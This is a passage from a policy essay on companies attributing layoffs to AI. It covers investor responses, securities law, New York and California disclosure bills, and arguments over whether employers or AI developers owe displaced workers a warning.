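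### Do companies blame AI for cuts it didn't cause?

Critics call this "AI washing". The research firm Forrester, quoted in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*, wrote that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI system ready to do the work. The article also describes a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60 percent said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do. This result is hard to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their company. Those 60 percent may work at companies that were much further ahead with AI, or they may have counted cuts they would have made anyway.

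A company can honestly attribute job cuts to AI before the software is ready to do the work. HP said in November 2025 that it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs as part of a plan to use AI to raise productivity, and it expected to save $1 billion by the end of its 2028 financial year (CBS News). If HP's managers believed AI would raise productivity, it was a real reason for the cuts. The attribution would be false if they would have cut the same jobs without AI. One critic told Fortune that companies were only hoping AI would cover the work, and that they announced it because "that's what they think investors want to hear". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has this hope or is pretending to, because it would make the same announcement either way.

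National job statistics can't show whether companies' claims about AI layoffs are true either. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no sign of an upheaval due to AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director much the same about claims of mass replacement. But the 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI are less than 0.1 percent of American employment, so the statistics would look almost the same whether all of those attributions were true or all were false.

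There is better evidence that some companies exaggerate their use of AI in general. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) studied Chinese listed companies that had talked about AI a lot before 2022 but invested little in it. After ChatGPT came out, they talked about it even more, while their investment fell relative to other companies in the same industry. The study did not cover layoffs, but it shows that companies may talk about AI to attract attention when they have invested little in it.

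### Do investors reward AI layoffs?

If companies credit AI for layoffs to please investors, the tactic doesn't seem to work very well. Analysts at Goldman Sachs found that share prices fell by an average of 2 percent after recent layoffs that companies attributed to benign causes, such as restructuring driven by automation (Fortune (2025)). Investors had usually welcomed such layoffs in the past.

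CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, shares in 13 of them had fallen below their announcement-day price, by about 25 percent on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). This is weak evidence, because 23 coin tosses would produce at least 13 heads about a third of the time. The prices are also not adjusted for wider market movements, so a fall could reflect a general decline in software shares that spring rather than the layoffs.

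Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the same companies had given a different reason. A company whose shares fall by 2 percent when it attributes layoffs to AI might have seen them fall by 6 percent if it had admitted that customers were leaving. Managers could therefore still gain by blaming AI, even though investors don't respond favorably. Managers may also blame AI because they believe investors will respond favorably.

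### One layoff, two descriptions

Suppose that the insurer is publicly traded, that its call centre is in New York, and that it lays off Dana and 59 others only because it has lost a large client. The AI agent has replaced nobody. The managers think that crediting AI will spare the company $300,000 worth of trouble with investors. They think that ticking the box on the state's form would cost $50,000 in bad publicity and a dispute with the union. (All the figures in this example are made up.)

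If the state compared each form with the company's public statements, caught 90 percent of mismatches and fined the company $100,000 for each one, a mismatch would have an expected cost of $90,000. If an auditor also examined one layoff in four, and each false claim found there that AI caused the layoff cost the company $2 million in fines and settlements, such a claim would have an expected cost of $500,000.

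| What the managers say | No checks | Comparison only | Comparison and audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI to investors, nothing on the form | +$300,000 | +$210,000 | −$290,000 |
| AI to investors and on the form | +$250,000 | +$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Lost client to both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without checks, the managers do best by falsely telling investors that AI caused the layoff and leaving the AI box blank on the state's form. If the state compares the two statements, they do better to tick the box, which makes the statements match but leaves both false. Telling the truth is their best choice only when someone audits the claim.

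Comparing the company's statements works better if the AI agent really did replace the 60 people, because ticking the box is then both honest and more profitable. But if the managers expect investors to dislike AI layoffs, they may blame the economy in both statements. The two would then match, and only an audit would reveal the agent's role.

A fine can also be too small to deter companies. If the state catches one blank form in ten, the fine has to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the $50,000 cost of ticking the box. California's maximum civil penalty of $30,000 would be too low, even if a court applied it to an incomplete notice. According to National Law Review, a New York bill called the "automation displacement protection act" would allow fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. Over 90 days, the maximum would reach $900,000, which is above the $500,000 threshold.

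### What securities law protects and punishes

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts more protection. Investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a public company's forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false. The act covers management's plans for future operations, which should include most staffing forecasts.

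The insurer's legal risk would therefore depend on how its managers phrased the claim:

- "We expect AI to let us operate with 100 representatives by the end of 2028" is a forecast. With proper warnings, the law protects it even if the insurer ends up needing 170.
- "Our AI agent resolves 60 percent of calls" is a statement about the present. If the managers know that the figure is 32 percent, they may be committing fraud.
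- "We laid off 60 people because AI now does their work" is a statement about the past, and the protection for forecasts doesn't cover it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, has already acted on a claim of the second kind. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its AI eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, when the vast majority of orders still needed human help.

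Companies can reduce their legal risk by attributing layoffs to AI they expect to use rather than AI that already does the work. This may be one reason so many announcements are about the future. David Shargel (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, warns that companies can still face serious consequences if regulators think they have misled investors. The 1995 act protects companies only from private lawsuits, so the SEC can still take action.

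Securities law does little for workers, though. Only people who bought or sold the company's shares can sue under Rule 10b-5, so Dana couldn't sue if a false claim about AI had led her to leave call-centre work. A 60-person layoff may also be too small to matter to a large insurer's investors. And companies are seldom liable for saying nothing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that an omission violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes what the company did say misleading. The insurer could keep its forecast of March 2027 to itself, as long as it told investors nothing that the forecast contradicted.

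### How to check what employers report

Employers would lose their easiest excuse for leaving AI out if they had to report it even as a partial cause. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would make employers state whether a layoff results "in whole or in part" from AI or automation and, if they know, what percentage of the positions it affected. An insurer that cut 45 jobs because of a lost client and 15 because of an AI agent would report 25 percent, whereas under California's "substantial part" standard it might report nothing. The bill also covers technology that has "materially altered" people's duties, which could soon be true of most office jobs. The disclosures would be more informative if employers had to state separately whether AI already does the work or they only expect it to.

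The bill would set up a two-year programme to evaluate how accurate the answers are, but it has no penalty for wrong answers. Audits would make the answers more credible. An auditor could ask the insurer for its contract with the AI supplier, the date the agent started and the number of calls it resolved each month. A year later, the auditor could check whether the insurer had hired new representatives or sent the calls to a contractor. New York received about 750 notices in the first year, so auditing a random 5 percent would cover about 38. Shargel notes that employees tend to know how much their employer uses AI, so auditors should interview them too.

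Payroll and vacancy data by occupation would be useful even if employers kept giving false reasons for layoffs, because headcounts are much harder to misreport. If the insurer reported its staff, hires and departures by occupation every quarter, the state would see the number of representatives fall from 200 to 160 while the company filled none of its vacancies. It could then compare insurers that had bought AI agents with those that hadn't. Most states' unemployment insurance records list each worker's wages but not their occupation, so employers would have to report more than they do now. Even these figures wouldn't prove that AI caused the decline, because moving calls to a contractor would have the same effect.

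Confidential reporting would reduce the cost of admitting to AI layoffs. The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2026, would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The state would publish the results by industry, region and size of business (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In early September the bill was still waiting for the governor's signature (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). If the insurer's answer were confidential, admitting to AI would cost it much less than the $50,000 in the example, and a modest fine would be enough to make it answer honestly. But Dana couldn't see the answer either.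 A state could keep the yearly reports confidential and still require employers to tell workers why they were laid off.

Employers that forecast job cuts honestly also need some protection, because most would say nothing if they faced heavy penalties for being wrong. A state could copy the 1995 act and shield an employer from lawsuits over a forecast to its staff if the employer gave a range, explained what could change it and published updates. The state should not copy the act's requirement to prove that someone actually knew the forecast was false, since that would also protect managers who never looked at the evidence. It could instead require the insurer to keep a dated record of the calculation behind its forecast. If the insurer had announced 10 to 70 layoffs and made none, the record would show whether its managers had a good reason to expect them.

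## Who should owe workers a warning, and what are the objections?

The main arguments for a duty to warn apply more strongly to employers than to AI developers, because an employer knows whose jobs are at risk and decides whether to cut them. The argument that best fits developers is that companies profiting from automation should share its costs, but this is a better reason to pay displaced workers than to warn them. The objection that warnings reduce output applies mainly to layoff notice, while the objection that they alarm people needlessly applies mainly to forecasts.

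| | Deployer (Dana's insurer) | Developer (whose model the insurer uses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Which role is at risk, and later how many jobs and when | What its next model will be able to do |
| Control | Decides whether to lay people off | Decides when to release a model, though the insurer could buy from a competitor |
| Relationship to Dana | Has employed her for nine years | None |

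### Workers make plans without information the company has

One argument for a duty starts from the plans people make:

1. Dana makes costly plans, such as taking out a mortgage, on the assumption that her job will last.
2. The insurer has information that casts doubt on this, and she can't get it anywhere else.
3. Anyone who knows that another person is relying on a doubtful assumption should say so if it costs them little.
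4. The insurer should therefore tell her.

Stan Winvick, an executive at the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, held a similar view. *Plant Closing* (1986), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, quotes him as saying that someone about to lose a job "has a right to know what is going to happen to them".

An employer might reply that employees can look for other work in secret and quit at short notice, so it should have the same freedom. Ehrenberg and Jakubson report that South Carolina once required employers to give two weeks' notice of a shutdown only if their employees had to give notice before quitting. But the worker has more to lose. Dana would lose her whole wage if the insurer laid her off, while the insurer would lose one of its 200 representatives if she quit.

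The argument is much weaker for a developer. Dana hasn't relied on anything it told her, and it can't tell her what the insurer will do. At most, it owes the public the facts that only it has, such as how well its next model answers insurance calls.

### A warning can save more than it costs

Another argument compares costs and benefits:

1. A warning can save workers and the public more than it costs the company.
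2. The company pays the cost and gets little of the benefit, so it stays silent.
3. A company should accept a small cost to spare other people a larger one.
4. It should therefore give the warning.

Ehrenberg and Jakubson argue that employers don't bear the full cost of a layoff because their unemployment insurance taxes rise by less than the benefits their former workers draw. They add that employers usually ignore the costs to the local community, such as lower tax revenue and more demand for social services.

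The Swedish study's best estimate is that longer layoff notice saves more than it costs, but a net loss is also possible. Nobody has made the same calculation for a workforce forecast. Even a clear net gain wouldn't settle who should pay. If much of the benefit goes to the public, the government could share the cost, for instance through a tax credit for early notice.

Publishing test results costs a developer little for each person they could reach. Suppose that testing a model on call-centre work and publishing the results costs $1 million. If one in a thousand of the country's 2,666,000 customer-service representatives gained $500 by using the results to make a decision, the total benefit would be about $1.3 million. But if as many people were misled and lost $500 each, their losses would cancel that benefit.

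### Companies that gain from automation should share the losses

The third argument is about fairness:

1. The insurer and the developer gain when AI replaces Dana.
2. Dana loses, through no fault of her own.
3. Those who gain from a change should bear part of the losses it causes.
4. The insurer and the developer should therefore bear part of Dana's loss.

This argument applies to developers even if they know nothing about Dana. Supporters of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly make a version of it in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), published by his office. In it, the civil rights leader Al Sharpton wrote that companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". But the bill would meet that obligation with money for training and a stronger safety net, funded partly by a tax on big technology companies.

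The premise about sharing losses is also disputable. A rival insurer that took customers from Dana's employer would gain from her layoff, but few people would say it owed her anything. Policyholders might also gain, through lower premiums. Her own employer is different because it chose to replace her after benefiting from her work for nine years. Warning her is one way for her employer to bear part of her loss, since the warning may reduce its output.

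### The plant-closing dispute of the 1980s

Members of Congress proposed a notice law in every Congress starting in 1973. In November 1985, the House narrowly rejected a bill requiring 90 days' notice. An earlier version would also have made employers consult unions about alternatives to a closure. Business groups called that requirement a "powerful weapon to block plant closings".

The following spring, the Office of Technology Assessment held a workshop with company executives, union officials and others. A survey of larger employers had found that white-collar workers received an average of two weeks' notice and blue-collar workers seven days. Blue-collar workers without a union received two days.

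Business and labour mostly agreed that notice was humane and useful, but business representatives objected to making it a legal duty. They argued that every closure was different, that a law would bring paperwork and audits, and that help finding a new job mattered more. Union representatives replied that good help depended on notice.

The Office found more evidence of benefits than of costs. It acknowledged that this was partly because notice was voluntary, so companies that expected high costs had probably not given it. It also studied three American forest-products companies whose Canadian subsidiaries readily accepted the local laws and customs on notice, though all three parent companies strongly opposed a legal requirement in the United States. This suggests that notice was less burdensome than its opponents expected.

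Some opponents may have feared that a simple notice rule would lead to compulsory severance or consultation. Ontario already required both notice and severance for large layoffs. President Reagan also opposed the WARN Act, but he let it become law in 1988, an election year.

### Unions and business on SB 951

Besides asking for better data, the California Federation of Labor Unions argued that SB 951 would give workers time to prepare and retrain. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), the Federation said AI was different from earlier technology because it was spreading through many industries at once. The Federation also said that when AI can't do the work, the remaining staff have to work harder. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, called the bill package that included SB 951 "an essential step forward" but said there was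 still a long way to go.

Business groups objected to both the principle and the details of SB 951. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, put the bill on a list of costly proposals. SHRM, which represents human-resources professionals, opposed it for going beyond existing WARN rules. A coalition led by CalChamber told the Senate committee that the bill should at least match the state's existing law by requiring 60 days' notice, exempting employers with fewer than 75 workers and excluding independent contractors.

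Legislators eventually did all three. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) still says CalChamber opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, though it doesn't specify which version.

Public employers wanted an exemption from SB 951. They told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) that they already had to negotiate with unions over technology that significantly affected employment. RCRC, an association of rural counties, repeated the request in August in its *Bill of the Week* (2026). A union contract may well give public employees more than SB 951 would, but that doesn't help those without a union.

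### Would workers slow down or leave early?

Executives at the 1986 workshop said that workers on notice did not produce less. One, whose company had sold or closed plants employing 25,000 people, said productivity rose in the last two or three months. A sawmill in British Columbia broke production records and had no accidents after its closure was announced. Ehrenberg and Jakubson also cite a study of 32 closures around 1960 in which notice rarely increased departures or reduced productivity.

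The Swedish estimate of a 37 percent fall is more reliable because it compares many companies and doesn't depend on managers' memories. If the output of the 60 representatives in Dana's layoff fell by the same percentage, and was normally worth what they were paid, two months' notice would cost the insurer about $147,000.

A forecast could cost the insurer more, even if it reduced effort much less. The insurer employs an average of about 180 representatives between March 2027 and September 2028. If the forecast reduced their output by 2 percent, the insurer would lose about $214,000.

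Early departures are a problem for some employers. One forest-products company gave notice at a plant in the South and then didn't have enough staff left to close it properly. Some companies refuse severance to anyone who leaves early, but this discourages people from taking a new job while they still have the old one. A bonus for key staff who stay is better for workers. If the insurer offered Dana $2,000 to stay until the end, she could still leave for a new job if it was worth more to her than the bonus.

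### Would warnings reveal secrets or slow adoption?

CalChamber's coalition told the Senate committee that detailed notices could reveal trade secrets, supplier relationships and plans for future products. It later pointed out to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) that employers don't have to publish their budgets when they blame a layoff on the economy.

This is a good objection to naming the supplier, which the enacted law doesn't require, but a weak one to telling workers which roles will go and when. If the insurer forecasts that it will need 100 representatives instead of 200, a rival could still infer how well the AI agent works. A developer has more to lose from publishing test results before a release, but it could publish them on the day of the release or give them confidentially to a government agency beforehand.

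Business groups also feared a "chilling effect" on AI, according to Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*. Requiring layoff notice should have only a small effect. Cutting 100 jobs saves the insurer almost $4 million a year in wages, before it pays for the AI agent, so losing $147,000 of output costs it about as much as delaying the savings by two weeks. Laws that let a union or court suspend the technology could cause much longer delays.

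Employers might also respond by hiring fewer people. But Ehrenberg and Jakubson describe a study of 23 countries from 1956 to 1984, which found weak evidence that notice laws raised the share of people in work and reduced average hours. Many of the laws exempted part-time staff, so employers may have replaced full-time jobs with part-time ones.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that SB 951 put heavier duties on employers for AI layoffs than for other layoffs of the same size. That is a reason to treat all layoffs alike, which a legislature could do by requiring more notice for every worker.

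### Would warnings cause needless alarm, or make themselves come true?

A false alarm does most harm when someone gives up something important because of it, as a student might by avoiding radiology. Other false alarms do much less harm. A Canadian pulp and paper mill gave notice to 140 people when its managers doubted that they could avoid layoffs, but it cut about 200 of its 870 jobs in under two years without forcing anyone out. Company officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the notices had helped workers face the reality of the cuts, though the 140 who received them might disagree.

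A vague warning may also lead too few people to act. The Office expected few workers to sign up for help until they knew they would lose their own jobs. An employer can deal with both problems by announcing a range and updating it, but a developer can't do this for individual workers.

In the 1980s, opponents argued that a warning could destroy a struggling company, because customers would stop ordering and banks would stop lending. The Office found this plausible but hard to document. Its closest example was a small IBM home computer whose sales fell sharply, despite big discounts, after IBM announced the end of production. The objection matters less for a profitable insurer that is shrinking its call centre, since the cuts give customers little reason to leave.

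The insurer's forecast could still affect its own accuracy. The insurer expects 40 representatives to leave before the layoff. If the forecast frightens 70 into leaving, only 130 remain, and the insurer may have to rely on the AI agent before it is ready. It would then lay off 30 people instead of the predicted 60, though 100 jobs would remain, as predicted.

A developer's forecast could influence far more employers. Managers who hear that AI will soon replace call-centre staff may freeze hiring before testing it. Publishing test results is less likely to cause this than predicting job cuts, because managers can compare the results with the calls their own staff handle.

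### Would employers avoid the rules?

Employers can stay below the notice thresholds by splitting a layoff into smaller ones. The version of SB 951 that the Senate committee considered in April would have made this harder by counting job cuts over 12 months. If the insurer laid off ten people a month, it would reach that version's threshold of 25 in the third month but would never reach the enacted threshold.

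Lower thresholds would affect more small businesses, which often can't plan far ahead. In 1986 Andrew Johnson, who represented more than 600 small electronics firms in California, supported notice as national policy but thought companies with fewer than 200 employees probably couldn't comply.

Employers can also avoid giving notice by cutting jobs through attrition, but this is often good for current staff. The Office described companies that cut up to a third of their workforce in a few years without forced layoffs, using early retirement, transfers, job sharing and attrition. If a notice law encourages more employers to do this, people like Dana keep their jobs, but applicants lose out unless employers also have to report unfilled posts.

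### Would severance, unemployment insurance or retraining do as well?

One businessman at the 1986 workshop argued that severance could achieve the same thing as notice. The Swedish evidence suggests otherwise, because severance replaced lost income but didn't lead to better jobs. Notice can also help workers get severance. In a study of California plant closings from 1979 to 1983, unions negotiated new severance benefits in 8 or 9 percent of cases with up to three weeks' notice, 59 percent with four to 12 weeks, and 80 percent with more than 12 weeks. Some of the difference may be because generous employers give both.

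Unemployment insurance helps people whether or not anyone predicted the layoff. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden released draft legislation to strengthen it. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes how the draft would set minimum standards for benefits, create an allowance for jobseekers the system does not now cover, such as gig workers, and pay benefits for longer in a downturn. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now.

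The longer benefits depend on the unemployment rate, so nobody has to predict job losses or prove that AI caused them. But the trigger could miss severe losses in a single occupation. If a third of American customer-service representatives lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would rise only from 4.0 to about 4.5 percent. Dana would get no extra weeks of benefits while looking for work in a shrinking occupation.

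Another part of the bill, Transition Wages, could give workers displaced by AI up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, according to Blake. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and Dana might struggle to prove that AI displaced her if the insurer had blamed a lost client. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this difficulty by calling for more support after job loss "for any reason". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) also argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

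Many of the other bills in Congress focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Training depends more on forecasts, because a worker who retrains for the wrong occupation may lose a second job to AI. It also works better with notice. The Office of Technology Assessment found that workers were much more likely to join a programme if it began before they lost their jobs. It estimated that a full programme takes two to four months to prepare, so sixty days' notice is barely enough.

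| Measure | Does it need a forecast? | Does anyone have to show that AI caused the job loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layoff notice | No | No |
| Severance | No | No |
| Longer benefits when unemployment rises | No | No |
| Transition Wages | No | Yes |
| Retraining | Yes, of which occupations will be hiring | Only if the programme is limited to AI layoffs |

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This could also put workers like Dana in touch with a union that might negotiate earlier warning for them.

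### What could companies have to disclose?

A legislature could adopt any of these duties separately.

| Duty | Who would owe it | Strongest reason for it | Strongest reason against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layoff notice | Deployer | The employer already knows who will lose their job and when | People on notice may produce much less |
| Statement of AI's role in a layoff | Deployer | Workers learn whether similar jobs may disappear too | Outsiders can rarely check whether it is true |
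| Notice of new technology | Deployer | Workers can negotiate before the employer decides on layoffs | It could delay useful technology that costs nobody a job |
| Workforce forecast | Deployer | Workers get time to save, train or move | Most of the people it worries may keep their jobs |
| Report on unfilled posts | Deployer | Applicants can see which jobs are disappearing | Employers can describe a permanent freeze as temporary |
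| Test results for each new model | Developer | Nobody else has them before the release | AI may do worse with real customers than in tests |
| Public forecast of AI's capabilities | Developer | Colleges and governments need years to adjust | Developers benefit from making their products sound powerful |

A company that builds an AI agent and uses it on its own help desk could owe all seven. It would also have the least excuse for giving no warning, because it knows what the next version can do and how many of its staff do that work.
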